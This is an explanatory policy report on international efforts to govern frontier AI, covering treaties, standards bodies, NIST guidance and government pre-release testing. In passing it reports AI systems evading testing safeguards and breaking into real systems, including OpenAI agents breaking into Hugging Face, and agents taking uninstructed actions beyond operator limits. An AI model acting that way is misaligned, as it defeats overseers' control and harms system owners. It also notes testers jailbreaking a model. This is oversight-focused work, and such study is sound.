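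The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights. Because "maintain" is enough, a state whose laws already do this need not pass new ones. Parties must also protect equality, privacy, and elections and other democratic processes. They must ensure that someone is accountable for harm and that people can complain. Where an AI system could significantly affect someone's rights, the state must have measures to ensure the system is documented well enough for that person to contest a decision based on it.

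Article 16, on managing risk, is the part closest to frontier safety. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and probable the harm is, continue throughout a system's life and, "where appropriate", require testing before first use. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it need not impose one. This duty concerns uses of AI rather than the training of a powerful model.

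The convention contains little that is specific to frontier developers. It sets no compute threshold and defines no dangerous capability. Its general duties could cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because such a model would threaten the right to life, but each state would have to work out how to apply them. Risks to health appear only in the preamble, as something the convention is meant to encourage states to consider. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

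#### How it treats private companies

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three declarations, which differ in how they treat private companies. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to them. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which it does not specify. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so a developer selling a model in the EU should mostly face rules it already had to follow.

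The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exclusion fits frontier AI poorly because some of the danger comes before release. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, the model was unreleased, but OpenAI's staff were working with it. It is unclear whether such internal use makes a model "available for use". Under the exception to the exclusion, the convention could still cover a test that might let a model reach other people's computers, but a government would have to argue this, probably after something had gone wrong.

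#### Who checks, and when it takes effect

Each party must give one or more bodies the independence, powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance at home. It must also report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. As is fairly normal for a framework convention, this one creates no court of its own and imposes no fines, and a party can leave on about three months' notice.

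Five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it can enter into force. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. A state that has signed but not ratified the convention does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties.

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, and the latest signature was Albania's in June. The EU counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because it is not a member. The convention therefore needed four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If all four arrived in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

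Enough states have signed to supply the required ratifications. Fifteen of the signatories are member states, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed as non-members. The United States signed under the Biden administration and looks unlikely to ratify under Donald Trump.

The convention might be more useful later as a base for narrower agreements. Its drafters expected that further instruments might supplement it on specific issues, and the conference of the parties can consider additions. A protocol on frontier models could therefore build on it. But the conference cannot begin that work until the convention is in force, and the countries with the largest developers would still have to join.

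### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At a ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the agreement that establishes the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation on AI and guide the technology's development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

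Safety is therefore one of the organisation's aims, but the ministry mentions no safety duties for states or developers. Its summary of the treaty does not cover testing models, reporting incidents, holding back dangerous systems, inspections or penalties. The summary may be incomplete, but a government that had persuaded 29 countries to accept binding safety rules would presumably have said so.

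The agreement seems to create a forum for cooperation and leave the substance of that cooperation for later. The forum could eventually produce standards, as other international organisations have. For now, joining commits a country to much less on AI safety than ratifying the European convention would, even though both are treaties.

Membership of the World AI Cooperation Organization has grown faster than ratification of the European convention. The founders include Brazil, Cuba, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Serbia, some of which are named in The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026).

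The two camps overlap. Georgia signed both the European convention and the Shanghai agreement. Kazakhstan, a founding signatory of the Shanghai agreement, joined mostly Western governments two months later in asking for an international body to verify AI safety.

### The United Nations and a global monitor

The UN already has two bodies for AI, but neither can regulate it. In August 2025 a General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits in an annual report. The assembly asked the panel for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others meet to discuss policy. The two bodies can give governments a common set of facts and a regular forum for discussing them, but they cannot require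 a developer to give anyone access to its models.

#### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for stronger controls on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. It makes three requests.

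Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and review by independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

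The first request is less strict than it sounds, because testing that a company makes mandatory in its own protocol is still legally voluntary unless a government also requires it. The signatories did not promise to pass such a requirement. Only the third request is new, and it asks states only to "explore" the idea.

A company that finds that its model has crossed a threshold may tell the public or its own government, as OpenAI did with Astra, but no rule requires other states to meet to discuss it. An institution like the one Stubb and Støre describe could change that, but it would first need common thresholds, because companies now set different ones and leave out different dangers. It would also need someone with access to a model to report that it had crossed a threshold. The phrase "enable verification" does not specify whether the institution's own inspectors or national bodies would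 do this.

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the text by the time Stubb's office published it. They included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. A day later there were 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, were not on the original list, nor were Britain, France and Japan.

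Trump rejected the idea within a day. In a speech to the General Assembly, he refused any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). He objected to international control itself, so changing the details of the proposed institution probably would not have persuaded him.

The UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports the Finnish transport ministry's account, in which the main message was that AI development should be well governed and centred on people, with its benefits shared more evenly. The Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the September call. She was not a neutral judge, and a message about good governance falls well short of a decision to set up an institution.

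The point about sharing benefits matters because countries with no frontier developers have reason to fear that a global monitor would keep useful models out of their reach as well as protect them from dangerous ones. Stubb and Støre tried to address this worry by asking that stronger oversight not widen the gap in access to AI. Any proposal that needs broad support at the UN will have to address it too.

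#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" board to other leaders. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. It monitors risks to the world's financial system and agrees on standards but cannot impose them. National regulators put the standards into their own rules, and members review one another's progress.

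An AI board of the kind Carney's comparison suggests would have the advantage of needing no treaty, and it could begin with a few willing governments. But the financial board works largely because its members already have regulators with legal power over banks. Many governments have no such regulator for AI, so a common standard would often be unenforceable.

Canada's artificial intelligence minister, Evan Solomon, has described talks with his G7 counterparts about an AI safety organisation (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). In September he seemed reluctant to present Canada as the leader of the effort. By 3 December he was telling reporters that something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

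Working through the G7 brings in the United States, the government whose consent matters most, but also gives it an early chance to refuse. A board without the United States could still agree on standards and share incident reports, but it would have trouble checking what happens inside American companies unless they allowed it to or the EU used access to its market as leverage.

### After the American midterms

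After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Barbara Moens and Henry Foy of the *Financial Times* reported that Brussels was renewing its push for a global AI pact (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Brussels hoped that a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies would make a pact easier to reach. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called work with Congress a chance to discuss global governance but warned that it would take time. Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of technology policy, said the EU was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are often international and likely to happen again.

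The argument for common rules is sound, but the election changed less than the EU might hope. The president still negotiates for the United States, and a new majority in Congress does not oblige him to sign anything. According to Uuk's summary, the EU has so far failed to persuade Trump. A treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress can pass a law that matches what other countries require, which might achieve much of the same result without a treaty, but Trump could veto it.

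The EU has also had to decide which proposal to support. Von der Leyen signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September. In November three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter asking them to back Canada's board as well. Those who joined them included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The two proposals could work together, with a small board starting soon and a UN institution following if enough states agree. They could also compete for the same officials and money while neither gets the power to inspect a model.

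## Technical standards from ISO/IEC and national bodies

To judge whether a model was dangerous, an international institution would need an agreed way to test it. Standards bodies have agreed on such methods for medical devices, aircraft and many other products, and ISO and IEC have published several AI standards since 2023. These mostly cover how a company organises its work. Documents on models' dangerous abilities are newer, come mainly from government institutes and are often still drafts.

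### How ISO and IEC make a standard

ISO and IEC are private organisations whose members are national bodies, one per country. They run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, count 45 countries as full participants and another 25 as observers.

A standard starts as a proposal, usually from a national body. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that ISO and IEC respond to needs their members identify rather than setting their own agenda. If enough members support the proposal and offer experts, a working group writes a draft. The national bodies on the committee comment, and the group revises the draft, sometimes more than once. The national bodies then vote, and the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all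 votes are negative. ISO and IEC publish the final text and earn income by selling it, so most standards are behind a paywall.

Developing a standard takes 18 to 36 months, and committees typically revise it every five years, though they can start sooner. Anthropic, by comparison, published five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. ISO and IEC have faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi think these routes are still slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny could let companies capture the standard-setting process.

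Each country has one vote, but some participants have far more influence than others. One of the 50 experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed described people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five hours. A multinational company can also place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain.

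However, interviewees said that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from SC 42. AI models can work without a common standard, whereas internet companies need common standards so that their equipment works together. SC 42 has therefore heard a lot from established technology companies but little from some of the companies that build frontier models.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 ask for

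ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard that covers how an organisation runs its AI work, not how any particular model behaves. Management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide what to do about them, and consider how the systems could affect individuals and society. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on topics such as data quality and information for users, and an organisation can omit any of them with a justification. The same requirements apply to a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications and to a company that trains frontier models.

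ISO/IEC 23894 gives advice on managing AI risk and adapts an older general standard, ISO 31000. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. An organisation first decides how it will measure risks and which ones it can accept. It then looks for risks, estimates how likely and severe each one is, compares the results with its criteria, and reduces the risks that are too high. Top management is ultimately responsible. The standard advises organisations to use several methods of analysis and to consider how risks might combine, but it does not list particular dangers, such as biological weapons, that every developer must check for.

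A company can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 but not for ISO/IEC 23894, because 23894 contains only recommendations. Before issuing a certificate, an outside auditor reads the company's documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records. The certificate shows that the company had a working management system for the activities it names. It normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and Infosys among the early users of 42001, but their interviewees said that few organisations had adopted international AI standards.

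Suppose a certified developer is about to release a model that can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. Whether the audit would reveal a problem depends on what went wrong inside the company.

| What went wrong | Would a 42001 audit catch it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody had responsibility for deciding whether the model was safe to release | Yes, because the standard requires clear responsibilities |
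| The company's procedure called for a biology test, and staff skipped it | Yes, if the auditor's sample included this model |
| Staff ran the test but let the model try each task only once, so it scored too low | Probably not, unless the company's own procedure required more attempts |
| The test revealed the danger, and managers accepted the risk and released the model | Not if they followed the company's criteria and recorded the decision |
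| An update gave the model the ability just after the audit | Not before the next audit, which could be a year away |

The auditor does not test the model, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. The Seoul pledge also leaves these thresholds to each company, but it has no outside auditor. A developer could include its safety framework in the procedures that its certificate covers, and an auditor could then check whether staff had followed it. This would improve on the present arrangement, in which companies mostly report on themselves.

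### How company frameworks compare with the standards

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards. They found that the frameworks and the standards each contained elements the other lacked.

The frameworks' main weakness was how poorly they linked a model's abilities to risk. Standards generally treat risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and the companies rarely explained how likely someone was to use that ability or how much harm would follow. It was therefore unclear whether a given level in one area, such as cyberattacks, was as dangerous as the equivalent level in another, such as biology.

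Aviation regulators use a more exact criterion. They allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers can use such a number because they have long records of how parts fail. Frontier developers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a precise figure from them would probably be a guess. They could still explain why they set a threshold where they did, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they seldom do.

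The frameworks also tend to start from a fixed list of dangers, whereas under ISO 31000 an organisation should search widely for risks and record the limits of its knowledge. The frameworks are often unclear about how a company that runs several kinds of test combines the results to reach a decision.

Most of the standards predate general-purpose AI and start from a product's intended use, which is hard to define for a model that has so many possible uses. They rarely call for outside testing, and the general ones do not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents. Some company frameworks include both outside testing and incident reporting. Some also use quick tests to decide when a fuller evaluation is necessary, or give the model extra tools during testing so that its score reflects what users could get it to do.

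Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. An earlier proposal, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), borrows from aviation and nuclear power and puts much of the risk work before the final training run, when changes cost less. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, maintains however that conventional risk management may not be adequate for the most severe risks, partly because companies have to prepare for abilities that no model has yet. That is a fair reason to add to the standards, but developers should still explain their thresholds.

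### NIST's guidance and its uncertain status

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes guidance that reaches companies faster than ISO standards do. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, released in January 2023, groups the work under four headings. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting in which an organisation uses a system and what could go wrong, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers prioritising and responding to risks. A 2024 supplement applies the framework to generative AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework suits almost any organisation and sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

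The first version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is apparently still current. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a revision in July 2025, but *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online guide, found no new draft by April 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework and a concept note for a version on critical infrastructure.

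NIST came closer to the frontier with NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of a document also known as AI 800-1. It covers people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, for example by making weapons or attacking computer systems. It has seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
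3. Protect the model from theft, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk of releasing it.
5. Reduce the risk before release.
6. Watch for misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

This guidance would be much more useful than 42001 for the developer with the dangerous biology model. An appendix applies it to chemical and biological misuse, and the developer would have to measure that risk before release to meet the objectives. But developers may meet the objectives however they consider appropriate, and nobody audits the result. NIST also acknowledged that an inexpensive test may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic tests do not confirm, and that a realistic test may itself be too dangerous or unethical to run.

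NIST released its draft guidelines on managing misuse risk on 15 January 2025. Five days later, Trump revoked the executive order that had asked for such guidance. The comment period ended in March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the processing of those comments as the latest step, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

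The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote the draft, has since changed its name twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also tests models by agreement with developers. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its new documents refer to "SI".

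NIST's AI 800-1 does not cover accidents, including cases in which a model does something dangerous that nobody asked for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) addresses such cases during training and testing. It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. Its ten practices, all voluntary, include monitoring the agents, protecting the monitors, strengthening containment before work resumes, and notifying the government.

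On 24 November NIST opened a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much more a model helps someone do than they could do without it, for example with an internet search. A reliable method could help avoid ambiguous results like those of the Anthropic-supported biology trial.

### Newer standards work closer to the frontier

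The first formal standards project specifically on frontier safety is American. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) announcement *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join project INCITS 594202x, which will write a framework for "managing unique risks from frontier AI". INCITS is the ANSI-accredited committee in charge. The project covers the whole risk management process for the most advanced general-purpose systems, and the announcement mentions cyber and biological threats.

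The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has publicly supported the project, so frontier developers may take more interest in it than some of them took in SC 42. The risk is that these developers will largely write their own rules, since an open invitation does little for people who lack the time to take part. The result will be a national standard, at least at first, but INCITS also prepares American positions for SC 42, so the text could later reach ISO and IEC. ANSI did not announce a completion date.

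Singapore took its proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on testing generative AI, straight to the international level when SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies attended. The proposal covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It is meant to make results repeatable and comparable between organisations and countries. If the work takes the usual 18 to 36 months from that meeting, ISO and IEC will publish the standard between October 2027 and April 2029, after developers have replaced today's models several times.

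#### What the government testers agree on

Government testing institutes can move faster because they don't need a formal vote. Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight points of agreement in February 2026 in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

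The points are sensible and fairly basic. Testers should decide what a test is for before running it, report their methods so others can repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, check test records for faults, and consider whether safeguards work differently in other languages.

The members had not agreed on whether a test should start from a "risk model", which is similar to the threat model at the start of a company's safety framework. They also had not settled how much to publish when the details of a test might help an attacker. Canada's institute later recommended being open about methods but keeping the most sensitive data secret, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

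In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned part of this consensus into detailed advice for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It recommends that evaluators compare a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements and watch for contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions in training and scores higher than it should. The advice draws heavily on AI 800-2, a NIST draft on benchmarks that was open for comment until the end of March.

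The network's advice leaves out red teaming, studies of human uplift and most of the special problems of testing AI agents. Frontier frameworks depend on this kind of testing, because a multiple-choice test cannot show whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks concerns a model that acts alone. The advice also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release. The members plan to work on agents next.

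### Should standards bodies leave the frontier alone?

Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, recommend that ISO and IEC concentrate on well-understood problems and general processes instead of trying to standardise frontier AI. Under their proposal, AI institutes and industry groups would write the detailed tests.

They argue that national bodies can agree on a text only when experts broadly know what works, and that nobody yet knows the best way to test the newest models. They also argue that, while a manufacturer can build and test a shipping container from a standard that gives its dimensions and the loads it must bear, a similarly detailed standard for testing an AI model would be out of date by the time it was published.

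The authors considered two other solutions. New organisations could replace ISO and IEC, as happened with internet standards. But internet companies had a commercial reason to cooperate, since their products had to connect, while safety standards mostly protect other people, so companies need outside pressure to cooperate on them. ISO and IEC could also use their fast procedures more often, but this would weaken the careful consensus that gives their standards authority, and they would still be slower than an AI institute.

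One objection to this evidence is that the interviews concerned fairness in language models, a subject on which countries' values and laws differ. An interviewee pointed out that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to use in Britain. Governments disagree much less about whether a model should help someone make a nerve agent. But they may still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for a useful model, and the argument about speed applies at least as strongly to dangerous abilities as to fairness.

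*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* partly answers the Oxford view. It proposes involving the institutes' experts in standard-setting and choosing which countries take part according to the subject. Like-minded governments could agree on safety thresholds, the United States and China could work on plans for responding to incidents, and the full ISO and IEC membership could handle subjects that benefit from wide participation. The testing network has made some progress in this direction on methods, but not on thresholds.

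The INCITS project may also be compatible with the Oxford view, depending on how detailed it becomes. A standard might stay useful for years if it required every developer to justify its thresholds, test before release and let outsiders check the work, but did not specify the tests.

Under the proposed division of labour, ISO and IEC would tell a company to have a criterion for unacceptable risk, and the institutes would tell it how to measure a model's abilities, but neither would decide how much risk is unacceptable. That is a political decision, and governments have mostly left it to the companies.

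### How a voluntary standard gains weight

The simplest way to make a standard binding is to write it into a purchasing contract. A supplier that promises to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and then loses it has broken the contract, and the customer may be able to end the deal or claim damages. Public bodies buying AI systems can make the certificate a condition of bidding.

In some industries, a few large buyers have changed how a whole supply chain behaves this way. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will happen with advanced AI, because there are few developers and their customers are spread across every part of the economy. A single hospital or bank has little bargaining power over OpenAI. A national government that buys for many departments has more, but it would learn little from a 42001 certificate about whether the model could help with a weapon. It would do better to ask for specific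 tests. This is one reason the work on evaluation methods matters to buyers as well as to safety researchers.

Legislators can also refer to a standard in a law. European standards bodies are adopting some ISO/IEC texts to support the EU AI Act, but have judged others inadequate for the purpose.

Trade law puts weaker pressure on governments to follow international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments should base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards where these exist. Rules that do so for a purpose such as safety are presumed under Article 2.5 not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to prove otherwise. A government that departs from the standards has a harder case to make if a trading partner complains.

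ISO and IEC standards have an advantage over other documents in trade law. The WTO's members have agreed that international standards should come from bodies open to all of them, so guidance from a ten-member network of AI safety institutes, or an American standard from INCITS, would probably not qualify. If ISO and IEC leave frontier AI to the institutes, the most relevant guidance may carry less weight in trade law than ISO and IEC standards do.

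Article 2.4 still lets a government set aside an international standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and national rules often differ from international standards in practice. A government worried about biological weapons could reasonably argue that a management standard does not address the danger. The agreement covers trade in goods, and it is unsettled how far it applies to a model that customers use over the internet.

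## Testing before release: voluntary access for governments and outside evaluators

Testers need access to the model as well as an agreed test method. Before release, only the developer has the model, so governments and independent groups usually have to ask for access. In the United States and Britain, developers grant it by agreement. The EU's AI Office also has a legal power to evaluate models.

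### What a pre-release test involves

The developer first decides how much access to give. Testers may only be able to send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. They learn more from a version with weaker safeguards or none. If the normal version refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are hiding it. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the safeguards.

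The tests range from fixed questions to long tasks in which the model attacks a practice network. DualChem, a recent example of the simpler kind, is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it with CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

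The developer normally sees the results and can fix problems before release. The public may see a summary, often later. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had been selling the model for about a month when the evaluation was published, and neither institute had the power to stop the sales.

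### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

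*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements allow developers to hand over models with reduced safeguards, evaluators from several agencies to take part, and some of the testing to be classified. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Forty is a respectable number for a small office, but it is hard for outsiders to interpret without knowing how long the testers had with each model and whether a developer ever changed its plans because of what they found. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note for members of Congress, points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The agreements also did not include every frontier developer.

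### The executive order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on pre-release testing on 21 May, with technology executives attending. He cancelled the event and told reporters he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China, according to PBS. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft order asked developers to allow up to 90 days of government review. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases, and the final order reduced the period to 30 days (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).

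Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June as *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

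Because the score is classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, whereas it can check the compute threshold in California's SB 53 for itself. The order also covers only models that are good at hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model on that basis alone.

Once a model is covered, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the government and the developer choose together to receive the model early. For example, if a developer plans to give a new model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The 30 days run up to the release to partners, which could come well before public release,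 although many summaries of the order describe them as running up to public release. The order does not cover what happens if a developer skips the partners altogether.

The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This statement applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court. An agency can therefore still use another law to hold back a model, and one agency soon did so.

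### What the government has done since

The White House finished the testing framework around the 1 August deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the framework covers hacking abilities and that officials invited Anthropic to a meeting about it the next day. Officials did not explain what they would measure or how they would report the results. They also would not say when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

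The White House testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticised how little they had revealed (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but less obvious reasons to keep the scheme's rules secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. It also notes that there are no public criteria for trusted partners. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory,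 as outside assessors, because they have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. However, this extra step would take up part of an already short 30-day period.

CAISI is publishing fewer reports of its own. In June officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that the findings help American developers compete (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI has since published guidance on testing, including the November draft on measuring uplift, but this doesn't replace the results of its reviews.

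Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the office also lost its director, Chris Fall, who had resigned by 20 July after his appointment in April, and that NIST's director took over temporarily. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provided no new money. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies have undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. Having fewer staff would be a problem under a mandatory framework too.

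### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements, which is why Parliament's business committee warned that its access is not guaranteed. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out planned laws, the British government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not enacted any. A law that only guaranteed access would be a fairly modest step, since developers could still release a model that the institute thought unsafe. It would, however, stop a company from avoiding an unwelcome result by withholding the model from the institute.

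### Evaluators inside the companies

A government tester who sees a model only for a few weeks before release could miss problems that arise earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord in which the White House asked companies to adopt four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have a board committee oversee everything. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The auditor checks the company's controls, so a company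 could comply without giving any outsider access to a model before release.

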